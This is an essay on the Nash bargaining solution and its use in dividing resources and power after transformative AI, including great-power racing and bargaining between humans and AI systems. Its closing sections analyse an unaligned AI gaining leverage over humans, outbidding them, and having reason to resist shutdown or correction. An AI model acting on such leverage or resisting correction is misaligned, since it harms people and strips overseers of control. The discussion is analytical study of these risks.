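# The Nash bargaining solution and the division of resources and power after transformative AI

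## The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. Economists still use it to model wage talks and the prices that firms pay their suppliers. Writers on the long-term future have also applied it to the larger problem of dividing resources and power after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could make enormous resources available, and somebody would have to settle who controls them. Forethought's essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a scenario in which a million people each own a distant galaxy and decide what to do with it.

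In the simplest version, two parties must divide one stock of resources. If they fail to agree, neither gets much. Many divisions would leave both better off than that, but each party wants a larger share for itself. The bargaining problem is which of these divisions they should choose.

### The terms of the problem

Nash (1950) began *The Bargaining Problem* with a way of measuring what each party wants. Each outcome has a utility, a number based on the party's choices among gambles. If a person's worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting a Cadillac, these can be given utilities 0 and 1. A Buick then has utility 0.7 if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of a Cadillac and a 30% chance of nothing. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so if utilities u describe someone's choices, au + b describes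 them equally well for any positive a and any b.

Each possible agreement gives the two parties a pair of utilities (u₁, u₂), and the set of all such pairs is the feasible set, S. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. A party's surplus is its gain over that point, u₁ − d₁ or u₂ − d₂. The Pareto frontier consists of the agreements from which neither party can gain without the other losing.

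Nash assumed that the feasible set is bounded, includes its boundary and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the set. Convexity is a mild assumption, since parties who could reach either of two agreements could also agree to toss a coin between them. He also made the stronger assumptions that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences.

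### Four axioms and a proof

A bargaining rule is any method that picks one agreement, f(S, d), from a bargaining problem. Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four such conditions, or axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: the rule picks a point on the Pareto frontier. If f(S, d) = u, then S contains no other point v with v₁ ≥ u₁ and v₂ ≥ u₂.
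- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged (d₁ = d₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b)), then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d).
- Scale invariance: if someone rewrites each party's utility as aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive, the solution changes in the same way, to aᵢfᵢ + bᵢ. The physical agreement stays as it was.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if S lies inside a larger set T with the same disagreement point, and f(T, d) belongs to S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).

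Scale invariance follows from Nash's theory of utility, so he does not list it among his numbered assumptions. Under the independence axiom, two parties who would settle on a certain agreement must still choose it if some of the other agreements turn out to be impossible.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the feasible point that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

among the points that leave neither party below its disagreement utility. This expression is the Nash product. With more than two parties, one multiplies all their surpluses together.

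The proof starts from the point in any bargaining problem where the Nash product is largest. Because the zero and unit of each utility are arbitrary, one can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the maximising point is (1, 1), where the product equals 1.

Suppose some feasible point (a, b) had a + b greater than 2. By convexity, the parties could reach a point a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) towards (a, b). The product there is 1 + ε(a + b − 2) + ε²(a − 1)(b − 1). For small enough ε, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. So every feasible point lies on or under the line u₁ + u₂ = 2.

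Consider next the whole triangle between that line and the two axes. The triangle is symmetric, so a rule that obeys the axioms must pick a point in it where u₁ = u₂, and efficiency pushes that point out to (1, 1). The real feasible set, leaving aside points worse than no deal for someone, sits inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). By independence the rule must pick (1, 1) there too. Undoing the rescaling gives the Nash solution of the original problem. (Nash himself drew a large square with one side on the line, which also encloses the points that are worse than no deal.)

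### A worked example, and a rival rule

Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of resources. A receives x and has utility x. B receives the rest and has utility √(1 − x), so each additional amount adds less to B's utility than the one before. If they fail to agree, both get zero utility. B would accept a sure quarter of the resources in place of an even chance of everything or nothing, while A would need a sure half.

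The Nash product, x√(1 − x), is largest where its square, x²(1 − x), is largest. Setting the derivative of the square, 2x − 3x², to zero gives x = 2/3, so A gets two thirds of the resources and B gets one third. Kıbrıs, who uses the same pair of utility functions for a tariff negotiation, notes that in general a party gains under Nash's rule when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, which gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain over the disagreement point, ignoring agreements that the other party would refuse. In the example, each party's best outcome is the whole stock, with utility 1, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x). This gives x ≈ 0.618, which leaves B with 38% of the resources, compared with 33% under Nash's solution.

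Both rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but they differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with a monotonicity axiom, which says that if new agreements become possible and the other party's best outcome stays the same, a party should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and on to (1, 0). Nash's rule picks the corner, giving each party 0.75. Then a discovery expands the frontier, so that it runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and drops straight down from there. Whatever utility the first party might insist on, the second can now have at least as much as before. Yet Nash's rule moves to (1, 0.7), which reduces the second party's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises both parties to about 0.77. Critics of independence hold that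 a party's claim depends partly on the options it gives up, even those nobody would have chosen.

The objection has force, but the replacement also has problems. *Fair Bargains* considers an arbitrator who can at least tell which party gains more. Such an arbitrator should never pick one pair of gains if swapping the two parties' gains in another feasible agreement would produce a better pair. Take a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 9), (8, 9) and (10, 0). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks roughly (8.3, 7.5), although swapping the gains in (8, 9) gives (9, 8), which is better for both parties. Nash's rule picks (8, 9). It always passes this test, in any units, because swapping two gains leaves their product unchanged and raising either one increases it.

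*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents in distant parts of the universe might compromise without communicating. It includes a case with three parties, two with the same goal and one with a different goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule splits the surplus evenly between the two goals, as though the pair were one party, while Nash's rule gives the shared goal two thirds. Treutlein counts this in favour of Nash's rule, but whether it is an advantage depends on whether parties or goals should count equally, which the axioms don't determine.

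### Dividing a cosmos: products against sums

The importance of scale invariance is easier to see when the stakes are large. Suppose A and B are dividing a billion galaxies, each values galaxies linearly, and both get zero utility if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives each of them half. If A then announces that every galaxy is worth a billion times more to A than to B, the Nash product becomes a billion times larger at every division, so the same division still maximizes it and A still gets half. The announcement has no meaning in Nash's framework because it doesn't change which gambles A would choose.

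The solution does depend on how each party values one good relative to another. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their possessions. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. Under the solution, Bill trades a book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Multiplying all of Jack's figures by a thousand would not change which objects they trade. Parties dividing a cosmos could likewise gain from trading near galaxies for far ones.

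A party can also gain under this rule by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is. If B in the worked example convinced others that its utility was linear, B would get half instead of a third.

Adding utilities produces very different results. If A's announcement is taken at face value, the sum is largest when A has every galaxy. The table shows the results of several rules in the earlier example, first with the original utilities and then with B's utilities doubled.

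| Rule | A's share | A's share with B's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Largest sum of utilities | 0.75 | 0 |
| Largest sum, with each party's best outcome set to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The case for maximising the product of the parties' gains is that it needs no common unit of welfare, gives no advantage to a party that exaggerates the strength of its preferences, and never leaves a party worse off than it would be with no deal. Maximising the sum of utilities can leave a party worse off, even after the utilities are rescaled. Treutlein gives an example in which two parties scale their utilities to have equal variance and then maximise the total. One party ends up worse off than it would have been alone, so it would rationally decline to join.

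The case for the sum starts from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If a group ranks gambles by expected utility, as a rational individual would, and finds one prospect at least as good as another whenever every member does, then it must be maximising some weighted sum of its members' utilities. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses this theorem against Nash's rule. If two people want one indivisible object, Nash's rule has them toss a coin for it, and ranks the toss strictly above giving the object to either person outright. No expected-utility maximiser could rank the options this way, because the value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes and so can't exceed the better one. Peitler considers the reply that the coin is fair, but answers that people may be drawn to the public ceremony of tossing it, and asks whether a secret toss would have the same appeal. He prefers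 the rule in the table's last row, and reserves the plain sum for cases where utilities have an absolute meaning, such as willingness to pay.

Another, simpler argument for summing utilities is that a rule that ignores exaggerated claims about intensity also ignores real differences in intensity. If one party represents billions of people who would live in those galaxies and the other wants to look at them, an equal split is hard to defend. But Peitler's rule also has an awkward result when both parties value galaxies linearly. The scaled sum is then x + (1 − x) = 1 at every division, so giving one party everything scores as well as an even split. Peitler allows a tie-breaking principle to choose among the divisions, but in this case that principle alone determines the outcome.

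### Bargaining weights and alternating offers

Dropping symmetry makes room for unequal parties. Kıbrıs reports that the remaining three axioms lead to the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

for some α between 0 and 1. The exponents are bargaining weights, and a larger one moves the agreement in that party's favour. When both parties value resources linearly and start from zero, a weight of α yields a share of α. In the worked example A's share is 2α/(1 + α), so equal weights give two thirds and a weight of one third brings A down to half. The axioms are silent on where the weights should come from.

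In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982, one player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer a period later. Both lose from delay, so the proposer offers just what the other could get by waiting, and the other accepts at once. If each period of delay multiplies the value of the surplus by δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of it, which is 0.526 when δ is 0.9 and approaches half as the time between offers shrinks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that the outcome approaches a Nash solution whether the players fear delay or a breakdown of the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that the weights depend on which of these the players fear. If they fear delay, the more patient player gets more. For example, discount rates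 of 1% and 3% a year give the patient player three quarters of a surplus that both value linearly. If they fear breakdown, the weights are equal, and the disagreement point is whatever each player gets if the talks collapse.

### A standard of fairness or a prediction

Nash described his solution both as what each party should expect from the chance to bargain and as a "fair bargain". Evidence for one of these claims need not support the other. In the same 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues deal only with prediction and set aside what a just agreement would be.

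B's one-third share in the worked example is believable as a forecast, because people who dread ending up with nothing tend to settle for less. As a standard of fairness, it needs a defence, since a party may be cautious precisely because it is poor. The disagreement point raises the same difficulty. A forecaster should use whatever fallbacks the parties really have, including any secured by threats, which Nash studied in 1953, but an arbitrator may have good reason not to use them.

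A weakness of the prediction is that it assumes each side knows the other's preferences. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary scheme can in general secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest AI bargaining agents left some gains from trade unrealised in this setting.

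Knowing the payoffs does not always lead bargainers to an efficient agreement either. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each for a different group. One asked for a plan, another chose the single plan to be voted on, and any "no" vote left every group with its fallback. Two of the four plans would have benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time. The model, which could see the payoffs, reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups gained under each plan, the figure rose to 31. Voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, so vetoes did not block any mutually beneficial plan. The study covers one model in one kind of game and does not test how bargainers split a surplus, but it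 shows that capable agents can miss the Pareto frontier, which every rule in the table above assumes they will reach.

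## Dividing the future between rivals before one of them wins

In most of the examples so far, both parties got nothing if they failed to agree, but rivals developing transformative AI can race instead. The winner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. Racing is a gamble until someone wins, and utilities in Nash's theory describe choices among gambles, so each rival's disagreement point is its expected utility from racing. If losing has utility 0 and winning has utility 100, a party with an 80% chance of winning has a disagreement utility of 80 and should refuse any deal that gives it less.

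### A bargain between two ideologies

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik (2013) imagined deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so their expected utilities from a race always add up to 100.

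A compromise can do better because each side cares more about some of the disputed things than others. The welfarists could remove the insects that matter least to the ecologists, keep the large animals, and add simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik represents the possible compromises with the Pareto frontier E = 100 − W²/100, where E and W are the utilities of the ecologists and the welfarists. The ecologists lose little from the first concessions, since raising W from 0 to 20 lowers E by only 4 points.

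Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. The Nash product is

(W − 20)(E − 80) = (W − 20)(20 − W²/100).

Tomasik calculates it at intervals of two points and finds the maximum near W = 34, E = 88. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3W² − 40W − 2,000 = 0, so the maximum is at W ≈ 33.3, E ≈ 88.9. The welfarists gain 13.3 points over racing and the ecologists gain 8.9. At even odds, the same frontier would give W ≈ 60.8 and E ≈ 63.1, so the welfarists' weaker position leaves them with only a little over half of what they would get at even odds.

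Tomasik admits that this conflicts with the common intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. He writes that such bargains are "necessarily weighted by power". Nash's symmetry axiom doesn't give the two sides an equal say, because the disagreement point already reflects their odds of winning. If the ecologists had reached their 80% chance by stealing the welfarists' computers, the formula would give the same answer. Ignoring how a side gained its odds is reasonable when forecasting what the two sides would sign, but it makes the formula a poor argument that the terms are just.

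The terms a group should accept depend on its odds of eventually winning, which can differ from its present strength. Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he would not accept an early compromise that gave it too little. He compares this to startup founders deciding whether to sell their company.

### Two great powers and one prize

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, log₁₀(r), so each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to utility. Winning therefore has utility 4 and losing 0.

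At even odds, the race has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each state 5,000. A state with probability p of winning values the race as much as 10⁴ᵖ guaranteed units, so it prefers an even split as long as 4p is no more than log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. Both states would therefore accept an even split if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, some deal still benefits both, but it has to give the likely winner more than half.

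Forethought does not use Nash's solution to choose among these deals. It leaves the states to divide the surplus "however they negotiate". One can apply Nash's rule to the same figures by choosing the favourite's allocation x to maximise

(log₁₀ x − 4p)(log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p)).

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the underdog would accept | Favourite's units under Nash's rule |
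|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | about 7,850 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | about 8,850 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | about 9,850 |

At 80-20 odds, the favourite gets about 7,850 units and the underdog about 2,150. With these utilities, Nash's rule guarantees each state a share roughly equal to its chance of winning everything. An even split would also leave both states better off than racing, but a favourite that bargained as Nash assumed would not accept it.

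Forethought also argues that the states should settle early. If they are rational and share the same information, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, but any movement away from even odds shrinks the gains from a deal. Suppose the odds are even today and the two states expect news that will make one of them a 90% favourite, without knowing which. The amount they can divide beyond the minimum each would accept will fall from 9,800 units today to 6,016 after the news. Under Nash's rule, each state would get 5,000 units by settling today. If they wait, each has an even chance of getting 8,850 or 1,150 units, which is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 3,200 or so.

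A state that is ahead might hope to gain leverage by waiting. Forethought grants this for the case where the states always split the surplus units in a fixed way, but replies that the weaker state could compensate the stronger one for settling now. Under Nash's rule, this compensation may be unnecessary. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning, and waiting is equally likely to lower that chance to 70% or raise it to 90%. Waiting is then worth about 7,800 units to it, slightly less than the 7,850 it could get by settling now.

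### How the result depends on what the parties want

These gains come from the shape of the utility function. If each state valued every additional unit as much as the last, an 80-20 race would be worth about 8,000 units to one and 2,000 to the other. These add up to all 10,000 units, so a deal could not give one state more without giving the other less. Tomasik makes the same point about two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. If the paperclip maximiser is twice as powerful, both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a race with those odds.

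Parties with linear values can still gain from a deal if fighting is costly. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) considers two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p and the costs of war to A and B are c_A and c_B, as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. Nash's rule picks the midpoint, p + (c_B − c_A)/2, so the side that would lose less from a war gets a share larger than its probability of winning.

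This range can disappear if the states disagree about the odds. If both are certain of victory, each will demand at least $80 of the $100. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that such disagreements are likely in an AI race, because satellite images can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs.

Rivals can also gain from a deal when their goals overlap. Tomasik imagines a staple design with room for paperclips inside. Suppose each unit of resources spent on staples could also produce half a unit's worth of paperclips, but the staple maximiser will include them only as part of a deal. Although the odds of winning are still two to one, Nash's rule now gives staples half the resources instead of a third, and the output of paperclips rises from two thirds of the maximum to three quarters.

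Some agents would rather gamble than divide resources, because they get increasing returns from them. If the value of a mind grows with the square of the matter used to build it, half of the available matter M is worth M²/4, while an even chance of having all of it has an expected value of M²/2. Two such agents would both refuse to divide the matter, but they could agree to draw lots and avoid the damage of a fight. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently used lotteries in this way to allocate construction contracts. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare.

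Nash's rule penalises caution, as in the earlier worked example, and the penalty can be larger here. If one of the two great powers values units linearly while the other, more cautious state keeps its logarithmic utility, the rule gives the cautious state about 1,380 units and its rival about 8,620, although each is equally likely to win.

The easiest bargains involve a party that wants only a limited amount of resources. Tomasik's example is an egoist who would be content with one immortal copy of herself. Suppose A needs a thousandth of all resources and has no use for more, B values resources linearly, and each has an even chance of winning everything. Under Nash's rule, A gets its thousandth and B gets the rest. A's probability of getting what it wants rises from 50% to 100%, and B's expected share rises from 50% to 99.9%. The division stays the same even if A's chance of winning is as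 low as about 1 in 500, because B would gain almost nothing by giving A less.

### Promises that a winner could break

All of these calculations assume that the parties will keep the agreement. Fearon pointed out that they might not, even when both know the odds and would prefer peace, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide one unit of resources every year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 10 units. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance from next year onwards, and war would cost it 1 unit. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. An even split for ever would be worth 5 to each state, so both would prefer it to war.

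Next year, however, A will be able to demand new terms. Fighting will then be worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to B, so A need offer no more than that. Even if A gives B the entire first year's unit, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to B. Since 1.9 is less than 4, B attacks. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

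AI could make the problem much worse. States often keep treaties because breaking them would bring sanctions and damage their reputation, but neither would deter a state with a decisive strategic advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that a state might therefore have a self-interested reason to attack a rival before the rival develops superintelligence, even if both would prefer that the rival succeed and share the benefits.

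One of several remedies Forethought considers is for the rivals to grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other takes more than its share. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, both care enough about the future, and no single violation is decisive. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunslingers, who cannot rely on repeated cooperation because the one who is shot in the back cannot retaliate. Forethought acknowledges that a state might secretly develop the technology it needs to break away.

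The states could also agree on terms for only 20 years or so and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a fixed term gives both sides a reason to race for the stronger position before it expires, and if one side is far ahead by then, the new terms will favor it.

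Other proposals depend on AI. Each state could give some authority to AI systems that would punish violations, including those by the state that built them. The other side would have to verify that these systems work as described. Alternatively, the rivals could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to enforce the treaty, or begin to merge their institutions, as European states did with trade policy and currency. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is "more hopeful than not".

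Joint development seems to best address the problem Fearon identified, because it prevents either side from gaining the leverage that would make its promises worthless. He observed that a rising state can benefit from giving away some sources of its new strength if doing so removes its rival's reason to attack. An AI leader might do the same by sharing chips or models, but it would have to act while it still had reason to fear its rival.

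### Settling now or waiting

Even an enforceable deal could be unwise. The usual advice is to postpone irreversible decisions until people better understand their values and what advanced AI makes possible. Forethought acknowledges that someone might sell a claim to distant resources because they can't imagine a use for it, and later realise that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* argues that the more radically advanced AI will change the world, the more important it is to make agreements beforehand and the harder it is to write good ones.

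Forethought replies that waiting also closes off options, because rivals can insure each other against losing only before they know who has won. It suggests safeguards instead of a ban. Parties might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it. A later AI model that both sides trust could void terms that were ill-conceived from the start. Society could also cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10%. Forethought concedes that no safeguard would block every bad deal without also blocking some good ones.

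A cap may sacrifice less of a deal's benefit than it appears to. Suppose the two great powers agree only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units. Each then has an equal chance of getting 9,000 or 1,000 units, which it values as highly as 3,000 for certain. By the same measure, the race without a deal was worth 100 units, and an even split is worth 5,000. Most of the benefit comes from not leaving the loser with almost nothing, and a modest promise also gives the winner less reason to break it. Clauses that void the deal are riskier for rival states, since the stronger side might use one to escape terms it no longer likes.

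Commenters on the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), which summarises the paper, proposed other kinds of agreement. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to interpret them. Michael Dickens argued that if the United States and China could cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. That would postpone the race, and so delay the point at which news of who will win destroys the gains from a deal.

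### More than two parties

Many states, companies and value systems could have a claim on the future. Forethought argues in its essay on moral public goods that distributing power widely creates more gains from trade if people can coordinate, because a project that each of a million people values slightly can be worth far more to them collectively than their private projects.

Maximizing the sum of all parties' rescaled utilities can leave one of them worse off than no deal. In Treutlein's example, the outcome with the largest total gives one party −1 and the other 3, when both would get 0 without a deal.

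Treutlein also suggests that the Nash solution could serve as a focal point, an answer that separate parties choose because each expects the others to find it natural. The solution follows from simple axioms, and several models of bargaining lead to it. Treutlein's argument concerns agents who cannot communicate, but rivals who can talk also need a way to settle on one deal. In Tomasik's example, every division on the frontier that both sides prefer to racing is an equilibrium, because if one side insists on its share, the other can do no better than accept the rest. A familiar rule could help them choose, though an equal split is more familiar than the Nash solution.

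The Nash solution has a weakness that appears only with three or more parties. It assumes that either everyone agrees or the whole deal fails, but in practice some parties could make a separate deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, three parties get 3 each without a deal. Nash's rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the first two can get 5 each by cooperating without the third, which can do little for them. A division of (5, 5, 3) would be stable, but the third party would gain nothing from the agreement.

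A breakaway deal can also harm those left out. In another example from Treutlein, two parties raise their payoffs from 5 to 8 by working together, while the third party's falls from 15 to 5. No agreement can give all three at least what they had without any cooperation and also keep the pair from breaking away. Forethought's general case for early deals is that the parties improve their own prospects and "nobody else is hurt". Treutlein's example is a reason to check whether anyone else is hurt before welcoming a deal between two leading powers, since the rest of the world could be the third party.

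## Leverage, threats and failed bargains between humans and AI systems

The two parties to a bargain could also be humans and AI systems. An AI might need human labour, chips and power stations, while humans might want what the AI can produce. Even if the two keep reaching agreements, the relationship can leave one of them worse off, because bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. That point can be lower than the party's no-interaction baseline (how well off it would be if the other party did not exist). Suppose humans had 60 units of some good before AI, and a conflict with it would leave them with 20. They should accept a deal that gives them 40, since that is twice what they would have after a conflict, but they would still be a third poorer than before AI.

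### When exchange protects humans

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this gap. Humans receive a share y of one unit of resources and the AI receives the rest. Human utility is 1 − e^(−sy), where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans held the whole unit with s = 1, so their baseline utility b is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI raises s to 10, a share of 0.1 restores that baseline.

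The AI turns each unit of resources into k units of whatever its goal is, where k is its capability. It is fully productive only if humans get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence from humans. The AI's utility is a weighted average of its own output and human utility, and the weight α on human utility is its alignment. Conflict costs humans a fraction of their baseline and may also cost the AI some output. The two sides agree on the share that maximises a weighted Nash product. (The AI's output jumps at the point where humans get enough to keep working, so the feasible set isn't convex and Nash's axioms don't single out this solution. Mohseni adopts it as a modelling choice.)

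An unaligned AI that humans cannot hurt gives up resources only to protect its own output. If it can produce a fraction θ of that output without human cooperation, it will give humans at most the remaining 1 − θ. If humans need a share x to match their baseline, exchange can keep them there only while θ is below 1 − x, which is 0.9 when x = 0.1. The AI's capability does not affect this condition because it multiplies output with and without human help by the same factor.

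A good deal may be possible and still not be the one the parties reach. Suppose the AI would lose a fifth of its output without humans, so it would pay up to 0.2, twice what humans need. With equal bargaining weights, Nash's rule maximises

(1 − e^(−10y) − d)(0.2 − y),

where d is human utility if talks fail.

| Fraction of their baseline humans would lose in a conflict | Human utility if talks fail | Human share under Nash's rule | Human utility under the deal |
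|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 | 0.144 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.105 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.088 | 0.59 |

The AI needs humans equally in all three rows. In the last row, humans sign a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI, because a conflict would be much worse. A larger bargaining weight for the AI would reduce their share further, towards the minimum that keeps them working or stops them from rejecting the agreement.

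Humans can hold out for more if they can damage the AI. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its maximum output in a conflict, the most it will give up to avoid one rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. But the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so Mohseni expects this leverage to shrink too.

### How much alignment would replace it

Once the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, they reach their baseline only if it cares about them. Giving them the share x costs the AI kx units of output and gives humans utility b. This is worthwhile to the AI only if αb is at least (1 − α)kx, so its alignment must be at least

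kx/(kx + b).

With x = 0.1 and b = 0.632, the bound is about 0.61 for a capability of 10, 0.94 for 100 and 0.994 for 1,000. The bound holds under any bargaining rule.

Mohseni warns that these numbers depend on the units chosen for the two utilities. Measuring the AI's output in units ten times as large would turn a capability of 100 into 10 and lower the bound from 0.94 to 0.61, without changing the AI's behavior. In any fixed units, the bound approaches 1 as capability grows, but only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. If human productivity grew as fast as capability, the bound would not change. For example, raising both from 10 to 100 reduces x to 0.01 but leaves the bound at 0.61.

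Much of the paper's pessimism depends on the premise that the value of the AI's goal grows with capability. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42% of them required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value grew with capability, and none did when it didn't. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

Alignment would also have to last, but an AI that leaves humans a tenth of its resources grows more slowly than a variant that keeps everything. If monitors confiscate half the resources of any such variant they catch, they must catch at least one in five to stop these variants from spreading.

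### Property rights, and an AI that needs nobody

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about exchange. They start from a prisoner's dilemma. Under current law, a company would want to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals only partly matched its own, and the AI would have reason to resist. Each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual conflict.

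Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans might then trade computing power for a cure for a deadly cancer. A long series of small trades would give each side something to lose by attacking. A contract could not secure peace directly, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it and it would help one side by making the other worse off.

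Mohseni replies that these rights keep the peace only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and the gains from trading with humans disappear as the AI becomes independent. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable for longer than many people think, but it guarantees only that humans add something. To stay at their baseline, humans must add more than the share they need. Laws could still protect them once they no longer do, but someone would have to enforce those laws, and if the enforcer is another AI, its alignment matters.

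The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Property rights could therefore help during a transition without settling what happens after it.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. It would take few resources to satisfy people who want only a comfortable life. Mohseni accepts this if the AI's goals are bounded, and agrees that humans would keep their baseline if the AI left them alone. But an AI could make them poorer without any hostility, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Many people may also value being able to correct an AI,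 and an AI with its own goals has reason to resist correction. If no amount of consumption would compensate these people for losing all control, even an AI with bounded goals needs some alignment to leave them as well off as before.

### Threats

In Nash's 1953 extension of his theory, each party first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and these choices set the disagreement point. A party can therefore get a larger share if it has the power to harm the other.

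Suppose A and B would each have 40 units alone and 100 in total if they cooperated, and both value units linearly. Nash's rule gives each of them 50. Now suppose A can commit to sabotaging B if talks fail, which would leave A with 5 fewer units and B with 30 fewer. The disagreement point moves to (35, 10), and the rule gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. B accepts because 37.5 is better than 10, but it would have had 40 if A had never existed. Treutlein notes more generally that bargaining over threats can leave a party worse off than it would be without a bargain.

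In this example, a party gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than itself. If B can threaten the same sabotage, the threats cancel and each gets 50 again, but failed talks would now leave each with 5 instead of 40. An arbitrator could make threats useless by keeping the disagreement point at (40, 40), though A would have no reason to accept that arbitrator.

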